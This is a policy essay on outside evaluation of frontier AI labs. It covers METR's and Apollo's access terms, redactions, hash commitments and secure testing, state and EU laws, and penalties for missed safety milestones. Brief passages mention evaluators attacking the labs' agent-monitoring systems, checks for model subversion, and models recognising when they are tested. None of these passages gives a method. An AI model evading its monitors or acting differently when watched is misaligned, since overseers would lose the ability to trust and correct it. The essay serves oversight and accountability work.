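METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is building a system of three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
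|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. It needs Anthropic's permission to publish its review, and Anthropic would have less reason to approve a damning one, so a favourable published review would be weaker evidence than one SecureBio could publish freely. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

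### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman responded to Anthropic's September commitment by pledging that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Since GPT-4, OpenAI had let outside teams test early versions of its models before release. Under the new agreements, assessors can also examine some of the material behind a model, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

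METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will use interpretability to help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

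Apollo has published the most detailed terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Milestones need claims this specific, but OpenAI and Apollo have not yet shown what evidence would count against each one.

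| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims, for specified models and periods |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information that is technically infeasible to provide, creates a security risk or is intellectual property |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others |
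| Publication | METR's own assessments, with no veto over findings | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest candidates. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

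Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff switched off a monitor for two weeks in August. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitor's logs. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but could not repeat the claim. This rule is reasonable because the engineer may have misunderstood, but a request for confirmation could also reveal who talked, and employees will know that. The day before Anthropic's October announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, which would reduce this problem.

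### Does this meet Altman's pledge?

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators have very narrow scopes. She said only two of the four seem to be really allowed to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

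OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships and that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, called the access "deep" and said it covers some of the most sensitive tools its researchers use.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the voluntary White House accord it had signed in September, without mentioning the earlier, stronger commitment.

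On the published terms, the critics are right about the first phase. An employee who finds something odd can usually message a colleague on another team and keep investigating, whatever the subject. Apollo can do this only within its four claims and with approved staff. But OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it is fairer to call the commitment "not yet met" than "broken". Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to employee-level access, even though METR cannot see the model architecture. Both companies could have avoided much of the argument by specifying in September which systems, staff and meetings an evaluator could access.

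### METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed

METR's largest published investigation at Anthropic began before the embedded programme and was separate from it. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute, records of headcount and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews, which by agreement excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a small number of cases.

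Anthropic combines its models' benchmark scores into one index, adapted from the one that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to compare models. METR estimated that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also drew on other evidence for its broader judgement that the pace had roughly doubled since the period from March 2024 to October 2025. That judgement has a wider range, of about 1.3 to 3 times.

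Outsiders could not have made METR's estimate from public models alone. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three such models had finished training between July and October.

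METR gave much less weight to informal Slack polls in which staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. It considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort and partly because individual productivity differs from the speed of the whole company. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for experiments. If coding had taken half the time on a project and nothing else sped up, the project would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

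The estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. But some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index has sometimes understated real-world impact. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

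The METR team had not expected to find a large acceleration. This makes the result somewhat more credible, because it is hard to suspect the team of finding what it was looking for.

### What the redactions left out

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information from the public version. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended on the missing evidence. It could also freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, according to a German copy of its summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

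One redaction matters for Anthropic's own capability threshold. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this number. Part of the threshold in Anthropic's policy is that AI research goes twice as fast as it would without significant help from AI. If we set the earlier speed at 1, the current speed is 2. If AI caused 80% of the increase, the speed without AI would be 1.2, and AI would be multiplying it by about 1.7. If AI caused the whole increase, the multiplier would be 2.

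On this calculation, METR's central estimates put Anthropic slightly below the threshold, although METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company had crossed it. The calculation also leaves out any help AI was already giving before October 2025, and counting that help would raise the multiple. Outsiders cannot settle the question without knowing how METR arrived at 80%.

METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report, publishing its review of the misalignment argument on 20 October and its review of the automated research section on 5 November. For the second review, METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic had stated in the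 August report that it did not believe its models had reached its threshold for accelerating research. The public report therefore made the acceleration covered by this threshold look smaller than it was, and readers could not have discovered this themselves. Redactions again limited how precisely METR could explain the difference.

Some of METR's other work took much less time. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found several. Both companies have good reason to keep the details secret until the vulnerabilities are fixed, but they could publish how many they have fixed.

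The next large investigation at Anthropic will show whether the October terms are better in practice. If Anthropic can redact only the three subjects named so far, it could not remove an internal survey or a headcount. But if it can treat most facts about how it trains models as "architecture", the public may see no more than it did in November.

### Sealing a test in advance

Some forms of checking depend less on trusting an evaluator. One of the simplest uses a hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file does. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code, which begins with 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a file from its code or to find two files with the same code, so someone can publish the code now and the file later.

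Take the invented audit, in which an outside institute hides 20 objectives in a developer's models. The developer's auditors must not see the list in advance, but critics might suspect the institute of replacing difficult objectives with easy ones after seeing the answers. The institute could proceed as follows:

1. On 1 March, it writes a file with the 20 objectives, the scoring rules and a long random string of characters.
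2. It computes the file's hash and publishes the 64 characters in several public archives that it cannot edit.
3. In June, the auditors examine the models and submit their answers.
4. On 1 July, the institute publishes the file. Anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the one from March.

The random string stops outsiders from guessing the file's contents. If the file held only one sentence with a pass mark between 0 and 20, an outsider could hash all 21 possible sentences and find the match. A random string of 128 bits gives each sentence about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible versions, far too many to try.

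A match proves that the institute had written the file by 1 March and did not change it afterwards, but not that the objectives were difficult or that anyone trained them into the models. A developer that sealed its own pass marks could also publish one hash for a pass mark of 10 and another for 16, and later open whichever file suited the result. To prevent this, the developer has to number every sealed file in a public register and open all of them by a stated date, and any file that stays closed should count as a miss.

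Developers should avoid sealing a whole milestone if they can, because outsiders could not then judge whether the goal was ambitious, or object to a bad test, until it was too late. Sealing the attack methods and publishing the date and pass mark is usually enough.

Hashes could also make redacted reports more trustworthy. METR could have published a separate hash for each of the roughly 100 pages of its full report, with a different random string on each page. If Anthropic agreed in 2028 that page 40 was no longer sensitive, METR could release that page and outsiders could confirm it had not changed since 2026. A regulator who obtained the full report could check it the same way.

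An auditor can use the same method to check a large confidential record. Suppose a developer has logs from 1,000 staged attacks. It publishes a hash of each log and the result it claims for that attack. After that, the auditor chooses 60 logs at random, and the developer shows them only to the auditor. If 5% of the claimed results did not match their logs, the chance that all 60 matched would be only about 5%. This check can detect misreported results, but not logs that the developer fabricated before computing the hashes. The auditor would have to watch some of the attacks to rule out fabrication.

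### Secure computers and hidden proofs

A secure computing environment lets an evaluator test a developer's model without either side seeing the other's material. The developer and the evaluator first agree on a program and inspect it. The developer then loads its model, the evaluator loads its secret test questions, and the program runs the test and releases only the score.

The simplest version is a computer with no network connection in a room that both sides guard. A more advanced version uses chips that keep data encrypted in memory and sign a record of the program they ran. If the chip is sound, the record shows that the agreed program produced the score, but not that the tested model is the one the developer uses elsewhere. To show that, the developer would also have to publish a hash of the tested weights and link it to the model's everyday outputs, as Anthropic's inference-verification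 prototype is meant to do.

Companies already sell chips with these protections, including some for AI. But researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from similar chips, and spreading a very large model over many protected machines creates more engineering problems. A sealed environment also makes open-ended investigation difficult. An evaluator who reads a strange transcript needs to look at the training data and ask somebody about it, and can do neither through a program that returns a single score.

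A *zero-knowledge proof* would remove the need to trust the chip. It lets one party convince another that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the input data. A developer could publish a hash of its model's weights, run a public test, and release the score with a proof. Anyone could then verify that the model with those weights had earned that score, while learning nothing else about the weights. As with a secure chip, the proof would not show whether the test was good or whether the developer had deployed a different model.

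The main obstacle is cost, because producing a proof takes far more computing than the original calculation. If it took 1,000 times as much, proving the result of a test that cost $10,000 to run would cost $10 million. Researchers have produced such proofs for much smaller models, but they are not yet practical for a leading model on long tasks. Hashes cost almost nothing, so developers have no good reason to wait for better technology before sealing tests.

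### What an outside name is worth

The companies still choose their evaluators. Reuters notes that experts regard this as a threat to independence, and an evaluator that expects a company to end the relationship after a harsh report has a reason to soften its findings. Money is a smaller problem for METR than for most evaluators, because it does not accept payment for its risk assessments and has raised commitments of around $71 million from donors. But AI companies give METR free use of their models, and it cannot do this work without access that only they can give.

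The record so far is encouraging. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February report in May, and Anthropic gave METR wider access that autumn. Goodfire's position is harder to assess. Mowshowitz thinks its role resembles contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and Goodfire declined. Contract work can improve safety, but outsiders should not treat it as an independent check.

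Letting someone other than management choose the evaluator would help. Mowshowitz observed that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August Risk Report but had not used it.

Evaluators also have very little time to review so much material. Six Apollo researchers working for four months provide two person-years of work, or six person-months for each of the four claims. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs wrote about METR's team in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to use most of its capacity to keep up with documents, and wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, called the arrangement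 exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

Krell is right that six people cannot examine everything, but they can examine a random sample and generalise from it. The 60 logs in the earlier example support a useful conclusion even though they are only 6% of the total. A small team that looks only at what the company suggests, or at whatever it has time to reach, cannot generalise in this way.

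The greater danger is that readers will give a company credit for checks the evaluators never did. "METR has employee-level access" sounds like approval, although METR may have checked only a few of the company's claims and rejected some of those. Evaluators can reduce this risk by publishing a list showing which claims they confirmed, disputed or did not examine. Apollo has promised that its reports will include the questions it could not assess. Developers should have to show the whole list whenever they cite the evaluator to support a safety claim.

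Embedded evaluators could check the roadmap goals that outsiders cannot grade. When Anthropic's central "eyes on everything" records fall due in January 2027, METR could randomly choose 20 recent AI development projects from those it has come across inside the company, without telling the team responsible for the records. It could then look up each project in the records. Finding all 20 would be good evidence that the system covers most such projects. If METR found only 14, it could publish "14 of 20" without revealing anything about the projects.

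## What a missed milestone costs the developer

If METR looked up 20 projects in Anthropic's central records and found only 14, Anthropic would have fallen short of its "eyes on everything" goal. Outsiders could then lower their estimate of how well the company can watch its own AI systems. But the roadmap sets no consequence for missing the goal, so Anthropic could keep training and deploying models as before.

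A developer may still feel bound by a milestone if it expects a miss to lead to bad publicity, staff departures, or action by its board, investors, regulators or the courts. So far, most of these consequences appear to be small.

### Reputation, staff and the board

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, without defining ASL-4 as fully as it had promised in 2023. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported this the same day. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Anthropic later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the original promise had also covered tests that would give early warning of that level. The story does not seem to have hurt sales. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and about $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, according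 to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

Staff may care more than customers do. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. A company that recruits this way risks losing staff or recruits when it breaks a promise. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers have recently broken with Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the company over safety concerns, spoke at a protest of more than 100 people outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. But the protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement and were not responding to a missed roadmap goal, so a company that met all its goals could still face the same protest.

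The board could penalize a miss directly, for instance by cutting executives' pay. At Anthropic, whether it does so depends mostly on the founders. Mowshowitz explains that they collectively control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is due to elect a majority of the directors, though one seat has special rules, and the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This arrangement protects Anthropic from shareholders who want faster releases, but it also shields the founders from punishment for a missed safety goal.

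### What the law does with a developer's own promises

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. The strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). If a company fails to comply with its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

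Whether a missed milestone breaks this law therefore depends on the milestone's wording and which document it appears in. Suppose a developer's framework says, "By 1 January 2027, our monitoring will catch 95 of 100 staged attacks." If the monitoring catches 80, the developer has failed to comply. If the framework had said "we aim to catch 95", the developer could argue that it complied because it did aim for 95. If the commitment had been in a separate voluntary document, missing it probably wouldn't have broken the law.

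Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and calls the RSP, which requires the roadmap, "our voluntary framework". The attorney general could argue that this label doesn't matter, because SB 53 defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the RSP well. Even if a court agreed, Anthropic could point out that the RSP calls roadmap goals "not hard commitments". Failing to maintain a roadmap at all would be easier to challenge than missing a goal.

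A developer can also remove a binding milestone before it falls due. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, along with a justification. A developer that expected to miss a target due on 1 January could delete it on 20 December and wait until 19 January to tell the public. The law sets no standard for the justification and does not require the itemised list of changes that Zhu recommends.

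SB 53 is stricter about false claims of success. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement, in its framework or elsewhere, about how it manages catastrophic risk. If a company announced that it had met a roadmap goal when its staff knew it had not, it could face a penalty even though missing the goal was legal. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exemption for breaking a commitment in the framework. A company that tried hard and narrowly missed a binding research goal is therefore in breach, although the penalty depends on how severe the violation was.

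New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, contains the same duty to comply with a published framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Missing a commitment in that framework would breach the duty, but it is less clear that a fine would follow. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes the attorney general's power to sue as covering false statements and failures to meet reporting obligations. The firm's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* summarises an amendment that cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million, and a later one up to $3 million.

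Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The duty to have a framework begins the same day (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also contains rules on publishing the audit results (official summary, LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). If a developer writes a milestone into its framework, the auditor will have reason to check it, so a miss would be harder to hide. The fines match New York's, and only the Illinois attorney general can seek them (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

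The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories must maintain a safety framework and send each update to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. If a developer misses a milestone it set for itself, the Commission could use that as evidence that the developer had not managed a risk properly, though the miss does not automatically breach the Act.

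| Law | Missed milestone in the framework the law requires | Missed milestone in a separate voluntary document | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Breach, if worded as a commitment | Probably no breach | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Breach of the duty to comply, though a fine is less certain | Probably no breach | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2028) | Probably a breach, which the yearly audit should find | Probably no breach | $1 million, then $3 million |
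| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Possible evidence of a breach | Possible evidence, but weaker | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are tiny for a company of Anthropic's size. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes. An attorney general could count several violations, but it would take about a thousand at California's $1 million maximum to reach $1.05 billion, which is 3% of $35 billion. California lawmakers had considered tougher terms. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Legislature's analysis of the bill, and an earlier draft described by the State Assembly would have required yearly outside audits from 2030.

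Lawsuits over actual harm could cost much more. Someone injured in an attack that a model helped plan could cite a missed milestone as evidence that the developer knew which protection it needed and went ahead without it. American courts often let juries consider a company's own safety rules, although breaking them does not by itself prove negligence. A precise milestone is therefore legally riskier than a vague one, regardless of what regulators do.

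### Protection for staff who report problems

A fine for false claims won't deter a developer if the only people who know the truth are afraid to report it. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and normally share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

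These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a false test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Lawmakers dropped contractors from the bill, a significant gap because developers often hire outside testers. The new rules also don't protect leaks to journalists.

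The same distinction between missing a goal and lying about it determines what an employee can report. If Anthropic missed a voluntary goal and admitted it, an employee would have no violation to report unless the miss created a serious danger. If it falsely claimed success, a safety employee could take the evidence to the attorney general. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, while Illinois' whistleblower rules take effect in January 2027.

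### Anthropic as a public company

Anthropic's stock-market listing lets investors hold it accountable for the accuracy of what it says about safety. Its prospectus mostly presents safety as a source of risk. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic, in a draft, called the returns on its safety spending uncertain and did not disclose how much it spends. Earlier that month, it had said that safety work received about 6% of its AI research compute in a sample week in July. It also told investors that models' awareness of being tested was "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

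The final document has 93 pages of risk factors. One is that models could develop too quickly for Anthropic to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports another, that Anthropic must judge whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee it will judge correctly. These warnings are useful to readers, and they also protect the company, which can point to them if an investor later complains that safety work fell behind.

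US securities law distinguishes statements of fact from *forward-looking statements*, such as plans and forecasts, and outsiders should draw much the same distinction. "Our monitoring caught 95 of 100 attacks" is a statement of fact. If it is false and would matter to investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can act. Shareholders can also sue if they can show, among other things, that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Buyers who sue over a false statement in the prospectus generally don't have to prove knowledge or recklessness.

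A promise such as "Our monitoring will catch 95 of 100 attacks by January" is a forward-looking statement. A 1995 law protects listed companies from private lawsuits over such statements if they label them as forward-looking and add meaningful warnings, or if the investor cannot prove that the company knew the statement was false. The law does not protect statements made as part of an initial public offering, and it does not prevent the SEC from taking action. A developer that misses a goal is therefore fairly safe if it stated the goal honestly, but much less so if its engineers had said the date was impossible before it was announced.

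The law also gives companies a reason to be vague, because courts usually dismiss lawsuits over statements too general for investors to rely on. In 2017, a federal appeals court ruled that Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics was aspirational and that shareholders could not sue over its chief executive's violation of it. Massey Energy, a coal company, had made more specific claims about its safety record before an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010. A judge let shareholders sue over those claims, and the case settled for $265 million. A lawyer comparing the two cases might advise a developer to write "we are committed to rigorous monitoring" without giving a numerical target.

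Investors can recover money only for losses on their shares, so a missed milestone that endangers the public without lowering the share price gives them no claim for damages. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its public purpose against profit. Shareholders with at least $2 million of stock can sue if they don't. But judges give a lot of freedom to directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest, and a missed milestone alone would make a weak case.

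Investors do not necessarily dislike caution. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% at the market's opening when the company announced that it had delayed its next pretraining run. One morning's price is weak evidence of why people bought, and Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in its prospectus. Still, a company that says it cannot afford to pause will need better evidence than a general claim that investors would object.

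### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises them:

1. Companies assess the risks before they train advanced models or use them internally.
2. Independent testers examine the models, and the government can block those it considers unsafe.
3. Evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
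4. Companies wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
5. Companies must meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

The fifth principle would turn an ordering condition into law. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* describes the principle as blocking development when models cross certain thresholds. A developer that missed the required safety result would have to wait, however much money it had. That is a much heavier consequence than a $1 million fine, and it suits the danger better because a fine does not make an unsafe model safer.

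Amodei had argued in June that regulators should be able to have unsafe releases "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The newer proposal also covers development, where many of the risks arise. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and does not want compliance with AI legislation to protect companies from lawsuits over harm. A leaked Anthropic draft bill had taken the opposite approach to state law. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the draft, said it would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

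The power to block models depends on the strength of the body that uses it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposal for mandatory pre-release evaluations by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under that proposal, the center could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the center missed a deadline. Amodei's thresholds would need the opposite default, under which a developer could not continue while a test was unfinished. Legislators would then have to fund enough testers to prevent long delays for safe models.

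Mowshowitz supports risk assessments and audits but doubts they would have much force. He does not know how to write a requirement for risk reports that xAI or Meta could not game if they wanted to. Other critics want stricter rules. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would make milestones for such systems unnecessary, but regulators would still need tests to decide which systems it covered.

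### Would penalties make developers promise less?

The main objection to penalizing missed milestones is that developers choose their own. Suppose a law fined them $100 million for each miss. A developer with a 60% chance of meeting a hard goal would face an expected fine of $40 million. An easy goal with a 90% chance of success would reduce that to $10 million, and setting no goal would reduce it to zero. The fine would push developers towards easy goals, from which outsiders learn the least.

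Some evidence suggests that developers respond this way. Mowshowitz cites Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework as proof that the company will write one document for the law and another "for real". Amodei defends the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will host embedded evaluators but will not otherwise slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. About a month after filing it, Anthropic announced that it was unilaterally delaying a training run. The company seems to have promised investors less than it was willing to do, as a careful lawyer would advise.

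This evidence does not show that SB 53 caused Anthropic to weaken its voluntary promises. Karnofsky was pushing for the softer RSP months before California enacted the law, and he gave other reasons for it. The small size of the fines may also matter little, since a company can fear the embarrassment and legal fees of a lawsuit more than the penalty. But the objection is probably right about voluntary research goals. A regulator that fined Anthropic for missing part of its alignment goal would have given every other developer a reason not to set one.

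The objection is weaker for action commitments, such as publishing a report or keeping a minimum number of safety staff, because a penalty for breaking them is unlikely to discourage ambitious research. The objection does not apply to goals set by law, because a developer cannot avoid those by promising less.

### Fining concealment instead of failure

Aviation regulators faced a similar problem, because pilots who feared punishment had a reason to hide their mistakes. US pilots can report an incident confidentially to a system run by NASA. If they report within ten days, the aviation authority generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that did not involve a crime or an accident. The authority gives up some fines and learns about dangers it would otherwise have missed.

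A law on AI milestones could work the same way. A developer that missed a research goal would pay no fine if it reported the miss, with the result and the reason, within, say, 30 days, but would pay a large one if it hid the miss or misreported the result. Legislators could bring SB 53 closer to this by extending its good-faith exemption to research goals in a developer's framework, provided the developer reports any miss promptly.

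To deter concealment, the fine would have to be much higher than California's $1 million. Suppose hiding a miss is worth $50 million to a developer, perhaps because it avoids delaying a release, and the chance of discovery is 25%. The fine must exceed $200 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the benefit. If embedded evaluators and protected staff raised the chance of discovery to 80%, a fine of just over $62.5 million would be enough. A $1 million fine would not be enough even if discovery were certain. Better access for evaluators and better protection for staff therefore let legislators deter concealment with smaller fines.

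Penalties for concealment leave developers free to set no goals, so the law would also have to require a minimum set of them. It could name four subjects, such as monitoring of AI agents, security of model weights, safeguards against misuse and alignment audits. For each, a large developer would publish its current result, its target, a date and how likely it thinks it is to meet the target. Developers would still choose the targets, but readers could see when a target was barely above the current result, and over several years they could compare the probabilities with what happened.

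Required milestones are more useful if every company takes the same tests. If five developers each invent a monitoring test, the one with the easiest test may report the best score. A developer would gain nothing from defining its own goal leniently if an independent body ran the same staged attacks against all five. The body would have to replace the attacks regularly, because developers would train for them, and adjust for differences in what the companies' AI agents can do. A common test could also focus every developer on the wrong danger, so developers should remain free to add their own goals without facing fines for missing them.

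Common milestones would also make the heaviest consequence, having to wait, less damaging to a developer. A developer that stops alone may lose customers to its rivals, whereas a common rule would stop any company that is not ready. Foreign competitors would remain a problem for a purely American law. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that domestic limits would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. That would reduce the advantage of ignoring the limits but not remove it, and a Chinese developer with enough computing power could still go ahead without meeting the milestones.
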